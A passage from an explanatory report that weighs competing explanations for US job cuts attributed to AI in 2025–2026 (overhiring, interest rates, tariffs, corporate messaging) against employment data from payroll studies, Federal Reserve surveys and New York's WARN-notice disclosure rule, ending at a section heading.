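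It can also be hard to separate overhiring from AI. A company is overstaffed when it has more employees than its work requires. If AI lets 80 engineers do what 100 did in 2022, a team that was the right size then is too large now. Its managers could truthfully call it overstaffed even if they made no mistake when they hired.

### Interest rates, inflation and weak demand

Gimbel named the Federal Reserve's earlier interest-rate increases as another cause of the weak job market. Higher rates make borrowing for expansion more expensive and can lead companies to look for savings. But the Fed was already lowering rates in September 2025, before most of the year's AI-attributed cuts.

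Goldman's analysts found that companies announcing layoffs in 2025 had faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending, and slower profit growth, than others in the same industries. They suggested that these companies might really have been cutting jobs to offset interest costs and falling profitability. A company's interest costs can keep rising after rates fall if it has to replace old, cheaper loans or borrows more.

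This evidence is stronger than a general suspicion because it compares the companies with their competitors. But it includes cuts that weren't attributed to AI, and it doesn't favor interest rates over AI as the explanation, since one would also expect capital spending and debt to grow faster at a company borrowing to build data centers.

Inflation hurt some employers. Health care companies announced 17,107 job cuts in January 2026, their most since April 2020, and Blumenfeld linked them to inflation, high labor costs and lower payments from Medicare and Medicaid. But by July 2026 Challenger had attributed only 39 health care cuts to AI since it began counting. In health care, at least, employers under pressure from inflation rarely blamed AI.

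Weak demand doesn't fit the job cuts at the biggest technology companies either, since sales at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce were growing at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Former Trump economic adviser Gary Cohn says tariffs are the reason* that corporate revenue across the economy rose 6.3% in the second quarter of 2025 and profits grew by a double-digit percentage. KPMG's chief economist, Diane Swonk, wrote that economic growth had "decoupled from the labor market", with much smaller payroll gains. In 2025, employers attributed only 9,802 job cuts to a downturn in demand.

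Some employers may have cut jobs because they expected business to get worse. Andy Challenger thought employers had decided on most of January 2026's cuts at the end of 2025, which suggested to him that they were not optimistic about 2026. Even a growing company has a reason to cut jobs early if it fears a slowdown, and it might well prefer not to tell investors about that fear.

### Why only 7,908 cuts were attributed to tariffs

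Few employers named tariffs when they announced job cuts in 2025. The Washington Times notes that Trump fully implemented his tariffs only in late summer, so they had little time to affect the 2025 figures. Employers attributed 2,061 cuts to tariffs in November, about a quarter of the year's tariff-related total, but none in December and only 294 in January, so the monthly figures don't show an upward trend.

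Tariffs can also lead to layoffs that employers describe in other ways. Cohn explained that tariffs raise the cost of a company's supplies. If the company can't pass that cost on to customers, it can protect its profit margin by spending less on labor. It might then truthfully attribute the layoffs to cost-cutting or economic conditions.

Procter & Gamble announced in June 2025 that it would cut up to 7,000 jobs over two years. The company called the cuts part of a restructuring, but it soon announced that tariffs would lead it to raise prices on about a quarter of its products, according to *From retail to tech, here are the 10 corporations* (Grantham-Philips, 2025). That maximum of 7,000 is nearly as many job cuts as all employers attributed to tariffs that year. It is unknown how many of the company's cuts were due to tariffs.

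Challenger's two most likely categories for hidden tariff cuts are "Market/Economic Conditions" and "Cost-Cutting":

253,206 + 81,392 = 334,598

If tariffs caused one in twenty of these cuts, the tariff total would triple to about 24,600. It would match the AI count if they caused about 14%:

(54,836 − 7,908) ÷ 334,598 = 14.0%

That is possible, and Procter & Gamble's case suggests that some job cuts caused by tariffs may be listed under "Restructuring" too. But the industry figures give a reason for doubt, because if tariffs had caused many layoffs listed under other reasons, cuts should have risen in industries that make or sell goods with imported parts and materials.

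| Industry | Cuts, 2024 | Cuts, 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apparel | 8,477 | 4,522 | −47% |
| Automotive | 48,219 | 32,201 | −33% |
| Consumer products | 42,931 | 45,259 | +5% |
| Electronics | 4,917 | 9,530 | +94% |
| Industrial goods | 22,876 | 20,823 | −9% |
| **These five industries** | **127,420** | **112,335** | **−12%** |
| Retail | 41,686 | 92,989 | +123% |

The five manufacturing industries together announced fewer cuts than in 2024. Tariffs may still have had an effect, since the number might have fallen further without them. But if a large number of tariff-related cuts were attributed to other causes, they are more likely to be in retail. Challenger listed tariff uncertainty among retailers' problems, along with higher prices and changes in how customers shop.

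Moving cuts from "economic conditions" to "tariffs" would not change the AI count. Tariffs could explain AI-attributed cuts only if companies under pressure from import costs blamed AI instead. The most likely candidates are Amazon, which sells imported goods, and HP, which sells computers and printers. Together they may account for between a third and two-thirds of the AI count. But their exposure to tariffs does not prove that they cut jobs because of them, and Andy Jassy said Amazon's October cuts were not really financially driven.

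### Did companies avoid blaming tariffs for political reasons?

Many executives were careful when discussing tariffs in public. Axios' *What America's top CEOs are saying about Trump's tariffs* (2025) reported that they stayed "mostly mum on tariffs for fear of retribution" until earnings season forced some to address the subject. *Trump's tariff rollout is so chaotic* (Troise, 2025) found large companies using the same vague phrases to explain their plans. Briefly's *These are the 3 phrases you might be hearing more of* describes companies avoiding the word "tariff" altogether after criticism from Trump.

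The fear had some basis. Trump had recently attacked Mattel, Ford, Amazon and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, according to Magzter's *Language minefield for CEOs in US when talking about Trump*. Such caution was not new. In The Fulcrum, researchers who had studied about 200 leading chief executives in 2018 wrote that most stayed publicly neutral on Trump, many because they feared retaliation.

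Business leaders had reasons for caution besides politics. Anna Tavis of New York University said in OPB's *Why CEOs are calm about tariffs in public* (2025) that they were trying not to add to investors' panic. Still, several companies openly challenged the tariffs by suing the president.

These accounts make it plausible that employers understated the role of tariffs in layoffs. But they are mainly about prices, business plans and politics, and none describes an employer that cut jobs because of tariffs and blamed AI. An executive who wanted to avoid offending the president could cite "economic conditions" or "restructuring" without mentioning AI.

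### Reasons to play down AI

Executives may also have a reason to understate AI's role. In early 2024, Andy Challenger thought his firm was undercounting AI cuts because employers feared the headlines. By August 2026 that fear seemed to have returned. He said in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) that a company seen as working hard to replace employees with software can acquire "a really negative perception". In a CBS News and YouGov poll that month, 61% of American adults expected AI to reduce economic opportunities for most people.

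Several companies that cut jobs that summer said they were not replacing workers with AI. Etsy said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI" but acknowledged that AI was changing the skills it needed. Patreon's chief executive, Jack Conte, said a 20% staff reduction did not reflect a belief that AI could replace people, although AI had "fundamentally transformed" how the company worked. Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 jobs it eliminated in July. If Microsoft had cited AI and Challenger had counted all 4,800, Challenger's AI count for July would have been 44% higher.

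These denials may be true, even if they were carefully worded. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company chose its wording deliberately to acknowledge both facts. But the denials show how much the count depends on companies' phrasing. Visa said AI would reshape its work, and Challenger counted its cuts under AI, while Etsy said something similar about skills but ruled AI out as the cause.

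Some laid-off workers suspect that AI played a larger role than their employers disclosed. In a survey by Resume Genius, another careers website, 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI was involved and 31% suspected it without being told, according to People Matters. The other 47% didn't think AI had contributed. Workers often don't know why managers cut their jobs, so their suspicions are weak evidence that employers hid AI's role.

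Goldman Sachs found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than others did (Fortune, 2025). This suggests that the talk was more than an excuse for layoffs, although a company short of money could also reduce hiring and talk about AI.

### When AI and cost pressure act together

A layoff can have more than one cause, though the debate over AI washing often assumes there is only one real one. Gimbel, one of the skeptics, gave the example of the Napoleonic Wars, when trade restrictions led British mill owners to invest quickly in machines such as the power loom, which then displaced weavers. She expects the next recession to be a major test of AI's effect on jobs for the same reason.

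Suppose a company has 100 support workers and could find itself in any of four situations (the numbers are invented):

| | No AI tools | AI tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No pressure on costs** | 0 jobs cut | 5 jobs cut |
| **Pressure on costs** | 10 jobs cut | 25 jobs cut |

A hypothetical company faces cost pressure, has AI tools and cuts 25 jobs. Without AI it would have cut 10, so AI made a difference of 15. Without the cost pressure it would have cut only 5, so the pressure made a difference of 20. The two effects add up to 35, more than the 25 jobs cut, because some cuts needed both causes. There is no correct way to divide the 25 between them, but Challenger's system would usually put all 25 under whichever reason the company gave.

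The company could honestly blame either AI or costs, but each explanation would be incomplete. If it blamed AI, critics could point to its financial trouble and accuse it of AI washing. If it blamed costs, the AI count would miss 15 jobs that the company would have kept without AI.

Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. In comments accompanying his firm's figures for April 2026, Andy Challenger said that "the money for those roles" was going to AI. Technology companies announced 33,361 cuts that month, 40% of the national total, according to CME Group (2026). Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, had made the same point in October 2025, saying that "AI's appetite for cash" might be taking jobs.

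Some companies have said they cut jobs to help pay for AI. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that eliminating 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI", and Autodesk gave a similar reason for cutting 1,000, mostly in sales. Ma and his colleagues found that companies announced more AI-related job cuts as they announced more AI investments, and that some cut jobs first to free up money. In those cases, software the company had yet to pay for could not already have taken over the work.

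Such a company could truthfully say that it cut jobs because of AI. Whether this counts as AI washing depends on how people understand the statement. It would mislead anyone who took it to mean that software now does the work.

### What a company's records could show

Someone with access to a company's own records could often determine which explanation is right for a particular layoff, which isn't possible from announcements and share prices. The table lists what they might look for.

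| Explanation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Software was handling a growing share of named tasks before the cuts, without more errors or longer delays |
| The company expects AI to do it later | Managers approved the cuts before the software had passed a realistic test |
| Money moved to AI | Managers cut payroll to meet a spending target for AI, including in teams that didn't use it |
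| Overhiring | The teams that grew fastest from 2020 to 2022 lost the most jobs, and work per employee had fallen |
| Tariffs or other costs | Profit margins fell on the affected products, and managers set a savings target before choosing which jobs to cut |

The order of events matters most in judging whether cost pressure or AI led to a round of job cuts. If managers decided in the spring to save $50 million and looked in the summer for jobs that AI might cover, the cuts began with cost pressure. If a successful trial of the software came first and led managers to review staffing, they began with AI. Emails and board papers would usually show the order, and they would be harder to adjust afterward than a press release.

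The records should also identify the tasks that AI took over, because an employer that can't name them has little basis for saying that AI replaced anyone. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that companies introducing AI should define the problem it is meant to solve, decide how to measure success and compare the results with the existing way of working. The same steps would help to check a claim about layoffs.

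For example, Andy Challenger described a large company that uses AI to answer employees' questions about its handbook and their benefits. He said the time saved went into longer conversations with employees about their careers. An investigator could count the questions, check how many still reach the human-resources staff and see whether the AI's answers are correct. If the company later cut human-resources jobs, the investigator would also need to know whether the career conversations had stopped or contractors had taken them over.

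A comparison between offices would be better still. Suppose the company in the earlier example had two similar offices of 100 support workers, both under the same pressure to save money, and gave AI tools to only one. If that office cut 25 jobs and the other cut 10, the difference of 15 would be a fair estimate of AI's effect. But the company would have to choose the office for reasons unrelated to its staffing. If it gave the tools to the office it already planned to shrink, the difference would include cuts that would have happened without AI.

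## Do employment data show workers losing jobs to AI?

Researchers have found no large-scale layoffs caused by AI across the economy in employment data, and US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Several have found that young people have more difficulty getting hired for jobs that AI could partly do, a change that Challenger's count of announced cuts would miss. They disagree about how much of this difficulty AI caused.

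### The job market in November 2026

US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The government also lowered its estimates of job growth in September and October by a combined 78,000. The unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a percentage point, only because the labor force, which excludes people who aren't looking for work, shrank by about 178,000. It had shrunk by 1 million over the year.

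When fewer people want jobs, the economy can stop adding jobs without unemployment rising. For that reason, Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong", but other analysts were alarmed.

The industries that lost the most jobs were leisure and hospitality (31,000) and transportation and warehousing (13,000), where AI is not an obvious explanation. A single month is also weak evidence, since payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

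National employment totals reflect immigration, interest rates and government cuts as well as AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers compare workers or employers that AI should affect differently.

### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab, a research center run by Martha Gimbel, tracks how workers are distributed among occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should be falling. In a 2025 article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, the researchers found that the distribution stayed mostly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

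That period ended before October 2025, when employers announced most of the year's AI-attributed cuts. The lab's 14 October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

A common way to measure change in the mix of occupations is to calculate the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. For example, if customer support fell from 10% of all jobs to 8%, two workers in every 100 would have to switch back. The measure covers the whole labor market and doesn't depend on what employers say about AI. But it can miss changes within an occupation, such as a company employing fewer junior programmers and more senior ones. It would also be zero if every occupation shrank by the same percentage.

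### The Stanford study of young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for changes within occupations using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The title refers to the birds that miners used to detect dangerous gas, because the economists think young workers may be the first to feel AI's effects.

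They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups, or quintiles. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed quintiles fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three it grew by about 10%. The study's main figure compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

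Nearly half of the 19% difference comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Suppose that 100 young people work in each kind of job, and that 10 who would have joined the exposed group take less exposed jobs instead. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. Something like this happened in the ADP sample, where total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so young workers did fall behind.

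Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to classify occupations by how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. That is what one would expect if AI were replacing some entry-level work, and it is harder to explain by a general slump in office jobs.

### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

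The 19% gap could arise because young people in exposed jobs happen to work for struggling companies. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more exposed and less exposed jobs within each firm, separately for each age group. They then checked whether the results differed between young and older workers.

For each firm, exposure quintile and month, they counted the workers of a given age. Their model can be written in words as:

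log(expected number of workers) = usual size of that group at that firm + change that month across all the firm's workers of that age + extra change for that exposure quintile

The extra change is the result they wanted. Suppose an insurer had the following staff (the numbers are invented):

| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 22–25, most exposed jobs | 100 | 72 | −28% |
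| Aged 22–25, least exposed jobs | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Aged 35–40, most exposed jobs | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Aged 35–40, least exposed jobs | 100 | 90 | −10% |

The insurer employs fewer people of both ages, perhaps because it is losing customers. Among young workers, the least exposed jobs show how much of the decline had nothing to do with exposure:

Young workers: 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90

Older workers: 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1.00

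Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is 10% lower than would be expected from the rest of the firm's young workforce, while older workers show no difference. The method removes the effects of anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally, such as a lost contract or a decision to hire fewer young people across all jobs.

In the real data, young workers' employment fell by about 7% in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, and by about 11% in the second most exposed quintile. Estimates for older workers were mostly small. The 7% is less than half of the 18% difference found between the same two quintiles when comparing whole occupations without separating firms. Differences between employers may therefore explain much of the 18% difference, although the two calculations also use different samples.

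The within-firm result has weakened since the study's first version. That version, from August 2025, reported a decline of about 12 log points (roughly 11%) for the most exposed quintile, using stricter rules about which firms to include. Applying those rules to the newer data gives a decline of about 5 log points, which is not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up, at about 13 log points. This pattern is odd if AI exposure is the cause, because the most exposed jobs would be expected to show the larger decline. The newer data use an improved method of matching job titles to occupations and fill in some missing titles, and the within-firm estimates proved sensitive to those changes. The study now emphasizes the simpler 19% comparison.

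The method can also understate AI's effect. For example, when Chegg lost customers to chatbots, it needed fewer employees of almost every kind. A comparison of jobs inside Chegg would not distinguish that from an ordinary business problem.

### What else could explain the gap?

A within-firm comparison cannot rule out causes that affect particular occupations at every employer. Education is the most serious of these, because jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers from 18% to 9%. In the sample that starts in 2021, the estimate falls from 19% to 6% and is no longer statistically significant.

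Economists can reasonably disagree about which figure to use. If graduates' prospects worsened for a separate reason, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is better. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books, so a fall in demand for recent graduates may be part of AI's effect, in which case the lower figure would understate that effect. Exposed jobs that don't usually require a degree also declined, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

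The timing is disputed too. Frank and colleagues, in another 2026 paper, found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge a large swing during the pandemic, when exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. These occupations have since lost about 30 points, leaving them about 17 points below their position in 2018 and 2019. They were back at roughly that position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the later decline was more than a return to normal.

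Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires. But when the Stanford team ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records, AI exposure remained important and remote work mattered less. One difference is that Lambert and Schindler identified junior hires by role, while the Stanford team used age.

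Interest rates explain less of the gap. Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept growing after rates began to fall. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not describe office work well. Overhiring by technology companies doesn't explain the gap either, since leaving those companies out reduces the decline only from 19% to 17%.

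The largest doubt is whether the result applies outside ADP's clients. The sample has few very small firms and an unusually large share of exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the result against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed in ADP's records, but by only 2% in the survey.

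Both sources show a relative decline of more than 20% in professional services, information and finance. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than those in less exposed ones. Some exposed jobs may therefore have moved from banks and software companies to hospitals and schools. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it estimates the population, which makes the survey's totals harder to compare over time.

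### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

Suppose a company has 1,000 support workers and 150 of them leave each year. It normally hires 150 replacements. If AI reduces the staff it needs by 5% in a year, the company can hire 100 people instead:

1,000 − 150 + 100 = 950

A company can eliminate 50 jobs and cut hiring by a third without dismissing anyone. It would pay no severance, file no WARN notice and have nothing to announce, so Challenger would count no cuts. Salesforce said it had shrunk its support team partly this way. Reduced hiring affects the people a company would otherwise have hired, who are often young because they are looking for their first job.

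The Stanford data fit this description. In these data, a hire is a worker who appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation is one who disappears from it. After 2022, hiring of young workers slowed more in exposed jobs than in other jobs. Separations fell in both kinds of job, by at least as much in the exposed ones.

That doesn't prove layoffs stayed flat, because separations include resignations as well as layoffs. If workers resign less often when new jobs are scarce, layoffs can rise while total separations fall.

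Unemployment data are consistent with the hiring data. In a Cleveland Fed study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not leaving their jobs faster.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such deterioration among new graduates. It used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the graduates' rate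 by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

These results can be reconciled. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a store manager is employed, so Fairlie and Wu would find no extra unemployment, while the Stanford team would find one fewer young programmer. Fairlie and Wu also tested for a jump in 2026. If AI had been gradually reducing graduates' chances since 2023, earlier summers would already include some of the effect.

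A much larger estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, an organization co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

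The 1.5 million is 27 times Challenger's AI count for 2025, but it is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The figure also depends on the trend they chose. With the labor force shrinking by a million a year, white-collar employment might have fallen short of its earlier trend even without AI.

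### What employers told the Federal Reserve

New York Fed economists survey firms in New York and northern New Jersey each August. The latest results, published in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), show that use of AI rose from 40% to 61% of service firms in a year, and from 26% to 51% of manufacturers. The table shows how service firms that use AI had changed their workforces because of it.

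| Response to AI, past six months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | similar to 2026 | 13% |
| Retrained workers | 35% | just over a third |

No manufacturer reported AI layoffs in either year. Among the 61% of service firms that use AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it, or about 2.4% of all service firms. Reduced hiring was almost four times as common, at about 9% of all service firms, though nearly as many had hired more people because of AI.

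Firms had expected more layoffs than they made. In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms using AI expected to lay people off within six months (Fortune, 2025). About the same share had expected layoffs in 2024, but very few followed through (New York Fed, 2025). The 2026 survey covers a slightly later period than those forecasts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason to be careful with announcements that cite what AI will do later.

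The bank's 2025 article also mentions a Dallas Fed survey in which 10% of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers. That is close to the share of New York-area service firms that had hired fewer people.

Firms answering such a survey have less reason to impress investors than those issuing a press release, so their answers are a useful check on Challenger's count. But the percentages are shares of firms, not workers, so an accounting firm that dismissed two people counts the same as a bank that dismissed 2,000. A regional survey could also miss all of the few large employers that account for most of Challenger's AI total.

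Most of the firms had also made little use of AI. At the typical service firm that had adopted it, only 17% of workers used it, and three-quarters of service firms called their investment in it minimal to modest. The low number of layoffs is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a company that rebuilt its operations around AI.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Another approach is to compare employment changes at firms that adopt AI with those at similar firms that don't. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the data company Revelio Labs, makes this kind of comparison using headcounts since October 2022. This approach is more direct than ranking occupations by their exposure to AI, because it starts with employers that use the technology.

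Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with other firms can mislead. A fast-growing company may buy AI tools because it has money to spend, which would make AI appear to create jobs. A company in trouble may buy them to save on wages, which would make AI appear to destroy jobs that would have been lost anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that such studies often measure adoption poorly. Firms may also change their hiring before they adopt AI, and their choices can affect workers at competitors that never use it. If an adopter wins customers from a rival and the rival lays off staff, a simple comparison would make AI appear to save jobs.

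The Stanford team couldn't make this comparison because ADP had removed the firms' identities, so they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. This supports an AI explanation, but states where people use Claude heavily probably also have more technology companies that overhired.

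A state project in California provides some of the only evidence of extra layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims for unemployment benefits to track AI-related job loss. According to the Stanford paper, its results include suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Claims are a good source for studying layoffs because they record people who have lost a job, though they leave out graduates who never got one. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because California has many of the technology companies that cited AI for their cuts.

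### Goldman Sachs' estimates

Goldman Sachs has used a model to estimate AI's net effect on jobs, including cuts that employers never announce. As of June 2026, it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI, according to Lichtenberg. At that rate, the loss over a year would be about 132,000.

Goldman finds a drag on marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also finds that industries that use more AI have had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a relationship it calls statistically significant. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. Wilkins reports that a Goldman memo from late October said the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. These patterns are consistent with the Stanford results but have the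 same weakness as evidence, because industries that adopt AI quickly also differ in other ways.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. The bank counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI, but the difference between the two figures is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out reduced hiring and the construction figure is measured against a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and laid-off workers may lack the skills for them or live too far away.

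The construction boom may have kept November's national job figures from looking worse. Contractors that do specialized work on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. The rest of the economy lost about 21,000. Not all of those gains came from data centers, but Ariane Curtis of Capital Economics called jobs related to them the "one area which continues to be a bright spot".

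Layoffs could still increase later. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One possible reason is that fewer workers leave voluntarily in a recession. If only 40 of the 1,000 workers in the earlier support team example left, instead of 150, a company that needed 50 fewer people would have to dismiss at least 10.

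### Where the studies agree and differ

| Evidence | Layoffs or departures | Hiring or finding work |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford payroll study | Departures fell in exposed and less exposed jobs | Young workers' hiring slowed more in exposed jobs |
| Cleveland Fed | No faster departures from exposed jobs | Workers from exposed jobs took longer to find new ones |
| New York Fed survey | 4% of service firms using AI laid off workers because of it | 15% hired fewer and 13% hired more |
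| California benefit claims | Suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates | Not measured |
| Fairlie and Wu | Not measured separately | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment |

Most of the studies that examine both hiring and layoffs find a bigger change in hiring. They disagree more about whether the hiring problem is large enough to show up in national data. The Stanford gap is big, but it concerns an age group that makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. In that sample, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against 6% for all jobs. A severe decline among junior workers is therefore compatible with the Yale researchers' finding of little change in the overall mix of occupations.

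The studies also use different baselines. The Burning Glass researchers compare white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend and find a shortage of 1.5 million jobs. Fairlie and Wu compare graduates with other workers in the same months and find no significant change. A slowdown that affected everyone would appear in the first comparison but not the second.

### How large an effect could the data miss?

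The job losses in Challenger's AI count could all easily go unnoticed in the official unemployment rate. The labor force has about 170 million people, so 0.1 percentage points is about 170,000 people. If employers had carried out all 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since 2023, and none of the workers had found another job, unemployment would have risen by only 0.13 points, including 0.03 from the 2025 cuts. The actual effect would be smaller because many of those workers have since found jobs.

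Goldman's estimated loss of 11,000 jobs a month could be too small to detect in monthly payroll figures. Payrolls rose or fell by more than ten times that number in several months of 2026, and the downward revision for September and October equals about seven months of the estimated loss.

The occupational mix is also an imprecise way to detect job losses from AI. If AI had eliminated 500,000 jobs in exposed occupations, the loss would equal about 0.3% of the roughly 163 million people employed. Researchers would have to distinguish that loss from ordinary changes such as the steady growth of health care, which added 17,000 jobs even in November, a slow month.

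Studies of young workers focus on a smaller group, but their estimates are less precise. In the American Community Survey, the 2% relative decline in the most exposed jobs has a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5% decline to a 1.1% gain. The survey is therefore consistent with no effect, but also with 55,000 missing jobs for every million young people in such work, which would match Challenger's AI count for all of 2025.

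The strict version of the Stanford within-firm comparison has an even wider margin of error. Its estimate for the most exposed jobs is a decline of about 5%, with a p-value of 0.26, which implies a margin of roughly nine percentage points either way. Even if AI reduced young workers' employment in those jobs by 10%, the test might not have found a significant effect.

A loss of several million jobs would be much harder to miss. If 3.4 million people had lost their jobs to AI and were still looking for work, unemployment would be two percentage points higher. Some could have stopped looking. The labor force did shrink by a million in the past year, but retirement and lower immigration can also shrink it.

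## Could governments count AI job cuts more reliably?

Governments could count AI job cuts more completely than Challenger does, because they can require employers to answer and can ask about people who actually lost their jobs. Establishing the cause is harder, because most official methods still rely on the employer's explanation. New York State asked for one in its layoff notices, and none of the more than 160 companies that filed in about a year cited AI or automation.

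### What a WARN notice contains

The WARN notice that an employer sends to its workers and the state normally lists the site, the expected date, the job titles and numbers affected, and whether the cuts are permanent. Federal rules require a reason only if the employer gives less than the usual 60 days' warning. The law is meant to give workers time to find other jobs and state agencies time to help them, which they need whatever the cause of the layoff.

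New York's WARN Act covers employers with at least 50 full-time employees, half the federal minimum, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. It requires 90 days' notice when an employer lays off at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of a site's workforce, or 250 in total. A company that dismissed 20 people at each of ten offices might still not have to file anything.

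### New York's question

Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that New York would ask employers about AI in these notices, and the state changed its form that March. The form now has a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Employers who tick it then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

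A little more than a year later, a review in the National Law Review found that none of the companies filing notices had ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported, on 3 December 2026, that no company had done so. It may rely on the same review, though, because it refers only to "the year since" the change.

The result covers every employer that filed, so if Amazon filed notices in New York for its October or January cuts, it left the box blank. That would be consistent with Andy Jassy's statement that the October cuts were not AI-driven, but not with Challenger's apparent decision to count them under AI.

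Challenger attributed 82,481 US job cuts to AI from June 2025 to March 2026. New York has roughly 6% of American jobs, so it would have had about 5,000 of those cuts if they were spread evenly. But most of the cuts came from a few employers based in other states, whose New York offices may have lost too few people to require a notice. New York's total of zero is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone answered falsely.

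The form itself may be part of the problem. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers still needed clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. Without that guidance, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A blank box can mean that technology played no part or that the person filling in the form skipped the question. Separate boxes for yes and no would at least distinguish these cases.

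### Why name AI to investors and leave the box blank?

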